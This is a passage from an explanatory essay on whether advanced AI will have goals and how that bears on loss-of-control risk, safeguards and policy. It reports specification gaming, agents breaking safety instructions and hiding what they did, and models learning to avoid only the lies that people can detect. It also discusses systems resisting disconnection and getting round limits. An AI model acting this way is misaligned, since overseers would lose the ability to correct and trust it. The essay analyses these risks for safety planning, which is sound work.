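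Hadshar found the strongest evidence for specification gaming, in which a system meets its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. In a boat-racing game, an agent that earned points for hitting targets circled repeatedly, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race. In another case, developers trained a healthcare program to predict the cost of patients' care. Less money had been spent on Black patients because they had less access to care, so the program rated them as healthier than they were.

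The healthcare program only made predictions. It harmed people without needing any goals, because its developers had chosen a bad measure of illness. Some of the best evidence for misalignment is therefore also evidence about catastrophe scenarios that don't require goals, and an analyst who treats all of it as evidence of power-seeking will underestimate the risk from those scenarios.

There was much less evidence for goal misgeneralisation. Hadshar could not tell whether this was because the problem is rare or because the systems of 2023 weren't goal-directed enough to show it. There were then no public examples of an AI system seeking power because of a misaligned goal. The review also drew on interviews with six AI researchers, none of them sceptical about existential risk.

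Much more evidence was available three years later. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties, including agency, self-preservation and strategic deception. Three of the researchers separately rated whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on this evidence. Deception had the broadest support, while the evidence weighed slightly against situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances.

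"Weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence, so it can't be converted into a value for *p*. None of the studies provided strong evidence that its results would hold in the real world. Uuk and colleagues think that real-world evidence about the most dangerous properties may be impossible to get responsibly, since researchers can't let a system escape to find out whether it would. The models in the studies also date from mid-2025 or earlier.

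The Hugging Face breach happened outside a laboratory, but it can still be read in two ways. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, says the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its graver concern is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. Better security would have been a good idea on either reading. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also doesn't take the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

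With little evidence to settle the matter, experts rely on their expectations about what kind of AI will be built. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 of them. One thought misaligned agents made a catastrophe "quite likely" if companies carried on as usual. Another expected many narrow, "proto-agentic" systems, each with a job such as managing a power grid, and said their estimates were therefore less extreme than if they had expected a single superintelligence.

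### Assuming goals as a precaution

One response is to assume that advanced AI will have goals until shown otherwise. Wrongly making this assumption would mean paying for some unnecessary safeguards, but if people wrongly assume that a system has no goals, it may get an opportunity to act on them that nobody can take back. Uuk and colleagues add that loss of control has a complicated chain of causes, so the evidence for it may look weaker than the evidence for a simpler danger that is no more serious.

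If the warning signs become rarer, the problem may have gone away, or the systems may have become better at hiding it. Carlsmith's reason for caution is that a more capable system is better at predicting which behaviour people will notice and correct. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect.

This is a strong case for assuming goals when designing safeguards. The designer of a bank vault assumes that a skilled thief will attack it, and an engineer who has to contain the grid manager should similarly assume that it is looking for a way out. But the vault designer's precaution does not imply that most of the bank's customers are thieves. An analyst who treats the precaution as a forecast sets *p* to 1, which makes the total in the invented example 12.7 per cent regardless of the evidence.

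The precaution is also of little use against slow disasters. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in an exchange with Cappelen and colleagues, considers the precautionary principle, under which decision-makers should avoid policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. If the harm accumulates, no single development raises the danger by much, so the principle may never rule out a particular policy. For example, laying off the engineers who checked the forecaster's numbers would have looked like an ordinary way to save money.

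### Reporting both branches

An analyst can treat goals as a condition and describe what follows in each case, rather than assume one answer. The analyst can ask whether advanced AI will be an agent unless developers take special care to prevent it, and whether advanced agents will usually seek power. The yes-or-no answers to these two questions produce four scenarios, which lead to quite different advice.

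| | Agents usually seek power | Agents usually do not |
|---|---|---|
| **Advanced AI is an agent by default** | Don't build advanced AI | Concentrate on other dangers, and consider what people might owe to such agents |
| **Advanced AI is not an agent by default** | Build it without agency, and prepare for someone who builds an agent anyway | Concentrate on misuse and other dangers that need no goals |

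In the lower left scenario, even if most developers behaved perfectly, a single one that didn't would still put the world in danger. This is easy to miss if a report gives only one overall probability.

The table lists goals as either present or absent, although they come in degrees. A coding agent that pursues a goal for a day and then stops doesn't clearly fit in either row. A conditional report can also be a way to avoid a decision. A minister has to divide one budget, and four scenarios without probabilities aren't enough to determine how.

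But the minister may not need a precise value for *p*. Suppose the government can afford to halve either the goal-directed risk or the other risk in the invented example, but not both. The goal-directed risk is 10 per cent times *p*, and the other risk is 3 per cent, so the two programmes are equally good when *p* is 0.3. Above that, halving the goal-directed risk is better, so advisers who disagree about whether *p* is 0.5 or 0.9 can still agree on what to fund. Disagreement about *p* affects the decision only if somebody thinks it is below 0.3.

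### Starting from how society uses AI

Bareis and colleagues would set the question of goals aside. They want analysts to pay less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to the conditions that any AI future depends on, such as who owns the infrastructure and who regulates it. They argue that political attention is limited, so speculative futures take time away from present problems. After their review of peer-reviewed papers, they drew up questions to ask about any claim that AI threatens human existence. They ask whether the claim equates machines with people, switches from today's AI to a vaguely defined general intelligence, or presents catastrophe as something one can calculate. They also ask whether it considers economic and political conditions, and whether its author gains from drawing attention to AI.

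Carlsmith's argument gets a mixed result on this test. He multiplies probabilities, and his argument concerns systems that didn't exist when he wrote it. But he calls his numbers unstable and subjective, considers how competition might lead companies to deploy dangerous systems, and discloses that he worked on existential risk at Open Philanthropy, among colleagues who mostly shared his concern. The test's questions help a reader see what kind of argument this is, but not whether 5 per cent is too high or too low.

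They are also designed to catch only exaggeration, so they don't test whether somebody profits from calling a product harmless. Baum points out that corporations have a long record of playing down risks to protect their reputations and avoid regulation.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a related position in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to take decades because organisations are slow to change how they work. They favour making society more resilient to harm from many sources over designing policies around a future superintelligence.

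Both positions suit the forecaster story and the early part of the grid manager story, where people made the decisions that mattered. They are less useful once the manager is in place, because the operators then need to know whether it will resist being disconnected. Slow adoption does not guarantee safety either, since the agents that breached Hugging Face did not need the company to adopt them first.

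### What official assessments assume

Official bodies have mostly defined the danger without reference to goals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines loss of control as AI operating outside human control with no clear way to regain it. This includes people passively giving up control as well as AI systems undermining it in pursuit of their own goals. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses the term for a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, whether the system is pursuing a goal of its own or just malfunctioning.

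According to Uuk and colleagues, loss of control is one of four systemic risks that developers of general-purpose AI must assess under the European Union's code of practice. The other three are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. People could cause all three with a model that has no goals, so the code effectively covers both goal-directed and non-agentic scenarios without estimating how likely either is.

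Uuk and colleagues define loss of control broadly, as developers' inability to reliably predict or steer a system, which would include a system that is merely erratic. But they review only power-seeking, because a system that resists correction is harder to recover from. A regulator who applied "weakly plausible" to loss of control in general would be extending it to gradual and accidental routes that the review did not examine.

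The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes in general terms the safety frameworks that many AI companies have. A typical framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and commits the company to measures such as restricting access if a model reaches one. A threshold for hacking ability requires no assumption about goals, because the ability is dangerous whether a criminal or the model itself decides to use it. The company's response may require one, because limiting access to trusted users guards only against the criminal.

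The frameworks differ in which risks they cover, where they set the thresholds and what happens at each one, so having a framework is weak evidence that a company has prepared for both goal-directed and non-agentic scenarios. The same report finds limited evidence that such measures work in practice. It also finds no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before a model's release.

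### Safeguards for one branch or both

Some precautions depend heavily on whether the system has a harmful goal, while others are useful in either case:

| Safeguard | If the system has a harmful goal | If it has none |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing its past outputs with what happened | Weak, since it may behave well while people are checking | Can reveal errors such as overconfidence |
| Searching for hidden goals | Could catch the problem before the system acts | Finds nothing, and the other dangers remain |
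| Screening users | Little help | Reduces misuse, but not honest mistakes |
| Building AI without goals | Removes the danger if it works | Leaves misuse and error in place |
| Limiting what it can do without approval | Helps unless it finds a way round the limits | Keeps errors small and restricts what a thief could do with it |
| Keeping manual controls and trained crews | Helps if the system can't interfere with them | Speeds up recovery |
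| Slowing a race between companies or states | Gives researchers more time to find bad goals | Reduces hasty deployment |

The case for the last safeguard doesn't depend on settling the argument about goals. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a country racing to build superintelligence might be overtaken by a rival, provoke a war, or lose control to agents far more intelligent than people. Only the loss of control requires AI with goals. A reader who considers that risk fanciful could still accept their advice that the United States work on safety, alone and with other countries, and avoid provoking a race with China.

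General precautions can be a good choice even if they reduce each risk by less than a targeted measure would. In the invented example with *p* at 0.5, halving the goal-directed risk reduces the total from 7.9 to 5.4 per cent, and halving the other risk reduces it to 6.4 per cent. Cutting both by only a third reduces it to 5.3 per cent, slightly better than either. If *p* is really 0.9, the general measure leaves a total of 7.9 per cent, which is a little worse than the 7.4 per cent from halving the goal-directed risk but much better than the 10.4 per cent from halving the other one.

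The details of a general safeguard can still depend on the branch. To prepare for the forecaster's blackout, an electricity company could keep its emergency plans on its main network and let software schedule the crews' training. Those arrangements would be useless against the grid manager, which could read the plans and cancel the training. Keeping the plans on paper and having people run the training would cost a little more but work in both cases.
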